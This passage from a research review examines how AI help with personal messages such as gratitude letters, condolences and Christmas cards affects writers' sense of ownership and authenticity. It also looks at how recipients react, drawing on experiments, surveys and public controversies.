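| Control, on a questionnaire | No clear difference | 0.003 |
| Usability | Higher with suggested text | 0.023 |
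| User experience | Higher with suggested text | 0.024 |

Participants used the ownership slider, which ran from −100 to 100, to indicate who the text should belong to. Among people writing reflections, those who got questions placed the text about 22 points closer to "Me" than those who got suggested text. For letters alone, the difference wasn't significant. People writing reflections rated the version that suggested text about 7 points easier to use on a 100-point scale.

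The two measures of ownership probably gave conflicting results because they covered different things. On the questionnaire, people reported whether they were the main contributor, had drafted the text and felt like its author. Someone who wrote most of a letter can agree with all of that but still give the AI a share of the credit on a slider.

Suggested text didn't reduce people's sense of control, perhaps because many of them still chose most of the words themselves. On average, they accepted only 12 per cent of the suggestions in letters and 18 per cent in reflections. One participant, who mostly ignored the suggestions, said seeing them "spurred my thought process". An experiment in which people had to use the AI's sentences might have found a larger loss of control.

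People who accepted more suggestions tended to feel less ownership. Among the 199 people who saw at least one suggestion, the acceptance rate had a correlation of −0.43 with the ownership slider, −0.35 with ratings of who had taken the lead and −0.24 with ratings of who had controlled the content. The correlations with the questionnaire measures were also negative, at −0.24 for ownership and −0.29 for control. People who accepted more suggestions also tended to rate the experience of using the system more highly (0.22).

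These links don't prove that accepting suggestions caused the loss, because people chose how many to take. Someone with little to say to an old teacher might accept more suggestions and also feel less attached to the letter. Accepting more had no clear link with how satisfied people were with their text or how willing they were to send it (−0.07), so a sender may be willing to send a letter that feels less like their own.

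The study has no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether Ami's questions preserved ownership fully or only better than suggested text did. Technical problems may also have made the questions seem better at preserving ownership, since Ami could take little ownership away from users when it didn't appear. About 16 per cent of those who got questions reported that Ami was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11 per cent of those who got suggestions.

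Bui and colleagues promised participants that their letters would stay confidential, so no recipients rated them. Among the writers who got suggested text, 10 per cent raised concerns about authenticity or voice, compared with 5 per cent of those who got questions. One letter writer called the suggestions "more fake and inauthentic".

### Who decides what the message is for

Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, studied people who reply to strangers in online mental health communities. Many members of these communities want to help but worry about saying the wrong thing. The researchers built PeerPen, a tool that could either draft a whole reply or revise one the user had written. When revising, it showed suggested deletions in red and replacements in green, and users could accept, reject or edit each change.

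In interviews, the 15 participants connected ownership with how much text the AI had supplied, but also with whether the purpose of the message was theirs and whether they had the final say over how to express it. Suppose Daniel decides to tell Ruth that he forgot her tomatoes because he never wrote the promise down, and that he feels awful. He might feel that the apology is his even after an AI rewrites every sentence, and feel less ownership of a shorter AI draft that he merely approved.

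This resembles Battisti's view that someone who apologises must do the thinking behind the words. The interviewees said that both the source of the purpose and the amount of AI text mattered, but 15 interviews can't show whether the source matters more.

Participants also expected that if many people used such a tool, readers would start to doubt replies written without it, which Kim and colleagues call "authorship spillover". This was a prediction, but it fits the Chinese experiments in which a short video about AI made people suspicious of messages that showed no sign of AI.

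Another way to protect ownership might be to make the AI sound more like the writer, as Gmail now tries to do, but the evidence conflicts. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), adapting suggestions to the writer's style raised ownership by about 0.43 points, even though people also used more of the AI's text. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) concluded that personalised AI undermines writers' autonomy and ownership, and Draxler and colleagues found that personalisation made no difference to their ghostwriter effect. The results may differ because a good imitation feels more familiar but gives people less to change, so they contribute less to the text.

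### More effective, less authentic

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* included an unaided group, which the gratitude experiment lacked. Its 550 participants each replied to two vaccine-sceptical social media posts, one based on statistics and one on a personal story. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with one of three kinds of AI help. They then rated their own replies on seven-point scales.

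| Kind of help | Effectiveness | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Co-writing with a chatbot, using the writer's own prompts | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Co-writing with ready-made functions | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Rewriting the writer's draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

All three kinds of help made people think their replies were more effective, but lowered the ratings for authentic tone by about half a point. Only the chatbot clearly lowered the ratings for authentic thoughts. However, its ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the ready-made functions, so the functions may be no better at keeping people's thoughts authentic.

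The rewriting group helps separate the effect of control from that of effort, because these people had already written a draft when the AI changed the wording. Saved effort is therefore a less obvious explanation for the drop in tone. They may have written rougher drafts because they knew help was coming, but the result still suggests that losing control of the wording can make a text sound less like its writer.

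The losses were modest, since even the lowest authenticity rating was well above the middle of the scale. AI help also had no clear effect on people's willingness to post their replies. The best predictor of that willingness was how effective they thought the reply was. The authenticity of its thoughts was a weaker predictor, and the authenticity of its tone had no detectable link.

People may therefore accept words that sound less like them if they think the words will be effective. That seems reasonable for an argument about vaccines, which can be right whoever phrases it, but a condolence letter may be effective partly because it sounds like the sender. The effectiveness ratings are only the writers' own opinions, so they don't show that the replies would persuade anyone.

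### Love and authenticity

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three University of Essex studies of creative work, such as writing, designs and craft projects. The 651 British and American participants each recalled one piece they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They then rated how authentic they had felt while making each piece, from 1 to 7.

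| Study | Felt authenticity, made alone | Felt authenticity, made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (201 Americans) | 6.14 | 4.95 |
| 2 (250 Britons) | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| 3 (200 Americans) | 6.15 | 5.30 |

The researchers also asked whether the work contained the creator's love, an idea they took from research on why buyers prefer handmade goods. In the second study, ratings of love fell from 5.60 for work made alone to 3.92 for work made with AI, the largest difference among the five qualities they compared. In a mediation analysis, love accounted for 0.68 points of the 1.24-point gap in authenticity, or about 55 per cent. When the analysis also included effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness, love accounted for 0.51 points and effort for 0.16.

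The authenticity gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for how much effort people thought they had put in, whereas the gap in the quality of the work disappeared. This suggests that people don't feel less authentic merely because AI saved them work.

However, "it contains love" and "I felt authentic" may be two ways of saying that you care about what you made. To test whether love causes the feeling of authenticity, Carson and colleagues tried to change it in the third study. Half the participants thought about what they had felt passionate about in the piece they made alone, and the other half about the parts they had felt indifferent to. The attempt failed. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of love (5.97 and 5.64) or authenticity (6.19 and 6.10). Carson and colleagues suggest that love for one's own work may be hard to change, and note that the authenticity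 ratings were already close to the top of the scale.

A bigger problem is that the participants had chosen when to use AI. Someone might write their daughter's birthday poem alone and use ChatGPT for a poster about bin collection. The poem would contain more love, effort and authenticity even if AI did no harm. The kinds of work did differ somewhat. In the second study, 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or DIY project as the piece they made alone, while 25 recalled one as the piece they made with AI.

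People felt less authentic the more central AI was to the work, but the link was weak (r = −0.13), accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Carson and colleagues take this as a sign that any amount of AI seems to reduce authenticity. It could equally mean that people used AI, whether a little or a lot, for projects that already mattered less to them.

People also felt slightly more guilt about work they made with AI, though the average in the second study was only 1.84 out of 7. Carson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hass and colleagues on emotionally meaningful messages. People felt guiltier when they used AI to write these messages than when they wrote them alone, apparently because it felt dishonest to pass off the words as their own.

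### When AI helps people say what they mean

Unaided writing doesn't give everyone full control of what they say, though these studies mostly treat it as the most authentic kind. A woman who has been learning English for two years may know exactly how grateful she is but be able to write only "Thank you for help". An AI tool that suggests better words might bring her note closer to what she means.

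The case is especially strong for people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak typed text aloud. According to *I, Robot?* (2025), AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while people speak 125 to 185. A 30-word joke takes two minutes at 15 words a minute, but only 12 seconds at 150. By the time the AAC user finishes, the others may have changed the subject, and they may have taken the silence for a lack of interest.

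*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes research in which AAC users gave up some control over their wording so that they could make a funny comment in time. In return they gained more control over taking part in the conversation, which mattered more to them at that moment. A measure based only on who chose the words would miss this. A reader who assumed that AI help meant little effort would also miss it, since even a short message can take an AAC user a lot of work.

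AAC users still care about sounding like themselves. The same paper reports worries that AI could make different users sound alike and a person's voice harder to tell from the system's. *I, Robot?* explores one way to address this, a system trained on what one AAC user had said before. Because the paper is an autoethnography, a study of the researcher's own experience, it can describe the trade-offs in detail but not show how common they are.

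Some autistic people use AI because others misread their tone. Haroon (2024), in *TwIPS*, tested a texting app with eight autistic participants. The app explains the tone of incoming messages, checks whether the user's own message has the tone they intend, and suggests other wording if the recipient might take it badly. The AI is meant to bring the message closer to what the sender intends, and the sender can decide whether it has.

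Asking another person for help isn't always a good alternative. *NeuroBridge* (2025) summarises a study in which autistic people preferred AI to human colleagues for help with communication at work, because it was more convenient, neutral and private.

But a message can express what someone means in words they wouldn't naturally use. Many autistic people already "mask", changing how they communicate to avoid being misunderstood. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users' social media posts, finds that ChatGPT can provide essential support but also risks "automated masking" that wears away a person's own voice. Whether the message is more authentic depends on whether authenticity means being understood correctly or sounding like yourself.

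In *Rewriting the Self*, 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote about something stressful in their lives, and GPT-4o then rewrote their accounts more constructively. Most felt less negative emotion afterwards, and the new versions were closer to who they wanted to be. But they also felt less ownership of the text and found it less true to who they were at the time. An AI-written note might similarly make Daniel sound like the grateful neighbour he would like to be, while overstating how grateful he is.

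There is less evidence on second-language writers. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment on business emails in which non-native English speakers benefited more than native speakers from suggestions several words long. The suggestions helped people with ideas but made writing less efficient. The experiment used GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's, and writers can benefit from a suggestion without getting closer to what they mean. Glikson and Asscher's experiments on multilingual workplaces measured reactions to apologies, so they don't show whether AI helps second-language writers say what they mean.

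AI can also move a text away from what its writer meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that extensive use of AI led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were more likely to say the text wasn't in their voice. In a separate test on essays people had written in 2021, AI models changed the meaning significantly even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

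That last finding matters most for people writing in a second language. A fluent writer can notice that "I regret what happened" is a weaker apology than "I'm sorry for what I did" and change it back, but someone who needs the AI because her English is limited may not see the difference. She could feel that the polished note says exactly what she meant, even though Ruth reads it as an attempt to avoid blame.

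### Whether the reader notices

There is only weak evidence that readers can tell when a writer feels a text isn't really their own. Hwang and colleagues showed work by their professional writers to 30 avid readers, who couldn't tell which pieces the writers had produced with AI. The readers were also less worried about AI than the writers were, and some were curious to see what it could add. But this was a small group reading literary work by strangers, and people may react differently to a letter from a friend.

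AI seems to remove some clues about the writer. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that AI polishing kept the core content but reduced variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. The researchers were also less accurate at identifying writers' personal traits from AI-edited text, according to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026).

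But a difference that appears across thousands of texts may not be noticeable in a single text. Ruth would be more likely to notice it in a note from Daniel if she had many of his old notes to compare it with.

The gratitude experiment offers a little evidence that writers can feel less ownership without the text becoming less emotional. The researchers had another AI model rate how deeply each letter expressed feelings, from 1 to 3. Letters averaged 2.87 when Ami had suggested text and 2.82 when it had only asked questions, not a significant difference. Most letters scored near the top, though, so the scale could easily have missed subtler differences, and a human recipient might look for something other than emotional depth.

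Senders and recipients can also disagree because they know different things. Cardon and Coman's participants judged heavy AI help less harshly in their own emails than in a supervisor's. Zhu and Molnar's readers gave Alex full credit for ChatGPT's work.

Carson and colleagues say the question they most want to answer next is whether audiences can detect how authentic a creator felt. They cite earlier research in which audiences agreed about which performers or artists were being authentic. But people can agree and still be wrong, as they often are when judging which texts AI wrote.

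Gratitude letters would be a good way to test whether recipients notice when writers feel less ownership of their words, if the writers agreed to send them. Researchers could randomly assign people to write alone, with questions or with suggested text, and ask how much each letter felt like their own. The real recipients would then rate how personal the letter was, after researchers had told half of them about the AI. If suggested text lowered both the writers' sense of ownership and the ratings from recipients who didn't know about the AI, those recipients must have been responding to the letter itself. If only the informed recipients gave lower ratings, they would be reacting to learning about the AI, and might give a low rating even to a letter that its writer felt was entirely her own.

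## Surveys, interviews and public cases

Experiments can suggest how Ruth would react to an AI-written note, while surveys can help estimate how likely she is to get one. However, some of the newest survey figures on personal messages come from companies that make money from greeting cards.

### How many people do it

Before Christmas 2025, Royal Mail, Britain's main postal company, announced that 11 per cent of people planned to use AI for their Christmas cards (15 per cent of men and 9 per cent of women). IPC, an association of postal operators, reported the figures in *Nearly 8 million Brits predicted to send AI penned Christmas cards* (2025), which does not give the number of people surveyed or the exact question.

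In November 2026, TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards* described a survey of 2,000 adults. About one in eight said they had used AI tools to help write sentimental messages in their cards. In a survey of 1,500 Britons by Moonpig, an online card shop, 43 per cent had used AI to help write messages of care and support, according to the trade publication Greetings Today.

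Royal Mail's 11 per cent and Moonpig's 43 per cent could both be accurate, because the first covers a single season's Christmas cards and the second covers any caring message. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a gentler word than "died" might count towards Moonpig's figure but not Royal Mail's. None of the three figures measures how much of the message the AI wrote, although experiments suggest this matters a good deal to recipients.

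News reports can also change what a poll appears to show. In Royal Mail's poll, 11 per cent chose Christmas cards from a list of festive jobs they might use AI for, which also included researching gifts (19 per cent) and finding party ideas (13 per cent). Using AI for cards could mean asking it for a joke or for help deciding who should get one, but *Nan'll never know*, in Swansea Bay News, reports that these people plan to "let AI do the wording".

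The headcounts also look too high. The UK has about 55 million adults, so 11 per cent of them would be around 6 million people, not nearly 8 million. One in eight would be about 7 million, but TechRadar gives 8.3 million. Both published figures are closer to shares of the whole population, including children.

Royal Mail's 2025 figure of 11 per cent covers plans for one Christmas, while the 2026 figure of 12.5 per cent covers anyone who has ever used AI for a card, so the two don't show that use rose. Even if the questions had been identical, a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen people could easily be off by 1.5 points.

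Card companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate AI use, but a surprising statistic can get them publicity. Zhu and Molnar, who had no cards to promote, found that 46 per cent of their American participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. That figure covers many more kinds of message than the card companies' surveys do, and people who take online surveys may use chatbots more than most. A substantial minority of people probably use AI for some messages, but the share who use it for a particular kind, such as condolences, is unknown.

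Royal Mail also asked whether people could recognise an AI-written card. Ninety per cent of over-55s weren't confident they could, but more than 60 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 thought they probably could. Since people do little better than chance at this in experiments, the older group probably judged their own ability more accurately.

According to IPC, 42 per cent of people saw receiving a Christmas card as proof that the sender had made a real effort to show they cared. AI may weaken that impression less in a card than in an emailed apology, because even if AI writes the greeting, someone still has to buy the card, find the address and post it.

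### What people expect of others

People expect others to use AI for communication more than they would themselves. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports this finding from two surveys, one British and one American, with samples chosen to resemble each country's population. Purcell also led the later trust-game experiments.

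The 477 British participants saw six examples of AI tools that alter text, voices or video. On a five-point scale of how likely people were to use each tool, they rated others at 3.73 on average and themselves at 2.80.

Each person answered both questions, and the contrast might have encouraged them to present themselves as more restrained than other people. In the American survey, the researchers therefore asked some of the 765 participants only about their own use and the rest only about other people's. Everyone rated how acceptable and how likely the use was, from 0 to 100.

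| Average rating | Participants' own use | Other people's use |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable it is | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| How likely it is | 40.4 | 71.4 |

The gap in expected use remained, at 31 points. Participants found other people's use slightly more acceptable than their own, so they weren't morally stricter with others. The double standard was in what they expected people to do. They rated their own use lower for likelihood than for acceptability, and the pattern was reversed for other people's use.

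For every extra ten points participants gave a tool for acceptability, they rated themselves 7.8 points more likely to use it, but other people only 3.4 points more likely. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect others to use AI less responsibly than they would themselves.

A less gloomy explanation is that Daniel knows his own standards but not Ruth's. If he thinks AI condolences are fine, he can predict that he might send one, but he can infer little about whether Ruth would. The link between acceptability and use would then be weaker for other people than for himself, even if he expected everyone to follow their own conscience.

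The claim that people overestimate others' use is also uncertain. If everyone in a representative sample answered accurately, the average ratings for their own use and for others' use should be about the same, because both describe the same population. The 31-point gap means that people overestimate others' use, underestimate or under-report their own, or both. Some may also have read "others" as "at least some other people", in which case a high rating is sensible.

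Zhu and Molnar's participants did not overestimate in this way when asked for percentages. Their average guess for the share of Americans who had ever used AI for a message was slightly below the share of participants who had done so in the past two weeks. Zhu and Molnar's survey was also more recent and covered only written messages, whereas the 2023 averages included tools that alter voices and faces.

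The British participants rated open AI use as clearly more acceptable than secret use (3.41 against 2.72). In the American survey, where each person considered only one of the two, the gap was just over three points out of 100 and not quite statistically significant. People seem to care about openness mainly when reminded that the alternative is secrecy.

The research that PsyPost reported in September 2026 found the same preference for openness, and also that people heavily overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. The findings match the 2023 ones so closely that this may be a later version of the same research, and it is safer not to count it as independent confirmation.

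Purcell and colleagues worry that these expectations could become self-fulfilling. Someone who believes that everyone else has ChatGPT write their thank-you notes may see little reason not to do the same. The surveys measured beliefs at only one point in time, so they can't show whether this happens.

These expectations don't necessarily contradict the evidence that people rarely suspect AI when they read an ordinary message. Someone can believe that AI use is widespread and still not think about it when a friend writes to her, much as people know that photographs are often retouched but don't inspect their friends' holiday pictures for edits.

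### Asking AI for advice

Some people ask AI what to say and then say it in their own words. In *From Content to Strategy*, Chang Wan and Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had used AI this way, 21 of them Chinese. The interviews took place between June and August 2025 and lasted about 60 to 90 minutes each.

Participants typically asked the AI to analyse a problem, such as why a partner was upset, and then asked what they could do about it. They were happy to have AI write polite, error-free messages at work. In messages to friends, partners and family, they still wanted its ideas but generally disliked its wording, which many found machine-like.

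One participant, Coco, lost all her money in a scam and felt her parents blamed her. The AI suggested they were worried rather than angry. This helped her think about her own feelings and later explain them to her parents, who were understanding. The AI greatly influenced that conversation, although Coco chose the words herself.

Wan and Hwang also asked participants how they would feel if others used AI to help communicate with them. Most took it as a sign of effort. Kelly, who had discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, said "I almost wanted to cry right then" because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her.

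Signalling theory can explain Kelly's reaction. A mother who didn't care about her daughter would be unlikely to ask anyone, including an AI, how to talk to her. Several participants said they turned to AI only after running out of ideas or finding other people's advice unsatisfactory. People who use AI as a last resort may take someone else's use of it as a sign that the person has already tried hard.

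The theory that recipients care about control fits equally well, because a sender who asks for advice still chooses the words. Kelly might have been less moved by a text that ChatGPT had written for her mother to copy.

A few participants were unimpressed. Phoebe thought that someone who used AI was taking a "shortcut" in getting to know her. Maggie called AI-assisted communication "a perfunctory act", even though she had used AI for advice herself and learned its formula of showing empathy and then offering suggestions. As in the surveys, people don't always judge others' AI use as they judge their own.

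Wan and Hwang suggest that recipients may see reflective use of AI as effort and AI-generated text as a shortcut. That is plausible, but their question asked about people using "AI tools to assist their communication", which could mean either asking for advice or having a chatbot draft the message. Phoebe and Cindy, who took AI use as a sign that a man wanted to continue their relationship, may have imagined different uses. To test the idea, researchers would have to tell some recipients that the sender had asked AI for advice and others that the sender had used an AI draft.

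A study of 26 people can show that some recipients find AI help touching, which researchers might overlook if they assumed that everyone dislikes it. It can also reveal reasons that a rating scale would miss. But it can't show how common the reaction is, especially since Wan and Hwang recruited only people who already asked AI for advice. These people know how much thought using AI can take, and they have an obvious reason to judge it kindly.

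The word "most" could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 per cent of young adults ask AI for advice about relationships, and 80 per cent of those users would see it as effort if someone else did the same. If only 30 per cent of other young adults agreed, the overall share would be 40 per cent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), so a view held by most users would be a minority view among young adults.

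### What teachers think students look for

A newer interview study offers a rare case where effort might matter even though control of the wording doesn't. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* reports interviews, held between March and October 2026, with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and one student. Nine of the teachers accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but eleven did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support students.

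Several teachers at government schools also refused to have AI mark quizzes, even those with answer keys. They expected students to look for evidence of the teacher's effort. With an answer key, a correct answer gets the same mark whoever checks it, so the teacher would give up little control by using AI. If students do mind, it is more likely because the teacher saved effort than because the teacher used AI's words.

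But these are teachers' beliefs about what students want, and the study included only one student, which is too few to confirm them. Students might happily accept AI marking if they got their quizzes back sooner.

When participants considered whether a teacher should disclose AI help, they saw disclosure as a way to learn whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Similarly, "I used ChatGPT" might worry Ruth partly because she can't tell from it whether Daniel read the result.

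### Public controversies and private confessions

Public disputes over AI messages show what people complain about when researchers aren't asking them questions. They are poor evidence of what most people think, because the angriest people are the most likely to comment and the news rarely covers AI-assisted messages that people liked.

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. A diversity office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College, in Tennessee, emailed students about the shooting and the need to look after one another. A line at the end credited ChatGPT with helping to write it. Students objected, and the office apologised.

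Students objected to staff writing about human connection without, as they saw it, bothering to reflect on it themselves. The email disclosed the AI use, so concealment can't have been the main complaint. The objection was mostly about effort. But university staff often draft emails for one another without causing an outcry, so the use of AI may have added to the offence.

The email also illustrates Sahebi and colleagues' disclosure paradox, since students might never have known about the AI without the last line.

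Google faced a different complaint over "Dear Sydney", an advertisement for its Gemini chatbot that ran during the 2024 Paris Olympics. In it, a father asks Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Google withdrew the advertisement from Olympic coverage after widespread criticism.

Again, viewers at least knew that AI was involved. Critics thought that a child's own letter, however clumsy, would mean more to an athlete than a polished one, and that the girl would miss the chance to work out what she wanted to say. They objected mainly to AI replacing her words and thoughts. The saved effort was part of the objection, but they would probably have made much the same criticism if her father had spent all afternoon improving the prompt.

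The critics didn't receive the letter themselves. An athlete who gets hundreds of letters might have been charmed by this one, or might not have wondered who wrote it.

Concealment is more prominent in the private admissions that the Associated Press collected for ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026). The artist Olivia Tai put a box in a San Francisco park with a sign inviting people to confess their AI secrets. One person wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Another had used AI for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother, who was turning 80.

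Tai thinks people's willingness to call these "confessions" suggests at least a little guilt. However, the word was already on the sign, and people who felt no guilt had less reason to stop. Danielle Hass's experiments provide better evidence. Hass found that people feel guilty about passing off AI messages as their own, and told the Associated Press that previous experience with AI made no difference to how guilty they felt.

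Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, suggests that people considering AI for their wedding vows imagine telling their partner, and not use it if that would make them uncomfortable. This test is useful for spotting deception, but people may also be uncomfortable because they fear an unfair reaction. A groom with dyslexia might dread admitting that AI helped him spell his vows, even though Tai and Scott Claessens, a researcher on the British outsourcing studies, think learning disabilities can justify AI help.

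Daters disagree about how much AI use is acceptable in messages. In ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), another Associated Press report, 22-year-old Clara Sullivan said she wouldn't answer anyone whose messages she knew came from AI. She objected to people's reliance on AI and its effect on their ability to think for themselves. Mason Naung, 25, could understand using AI for an opening line, but would consider it a "small red flag" if it continued after the first exchanges.

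Dani Cohen, 27, would much rather get an AI-written farewell from someone she had dated a few times than never hear from them again. She is comparing an AI message with silence, whereas most experiments compare it with a message the sender wrote. Half of the people in Moonpig's survey said they had delayed writing to a struggling friend or relative because they didn't know what to say. If Daniel is one of them, using AI may make his note to Ruth less personal, but it may also help him send it while she still needs it.
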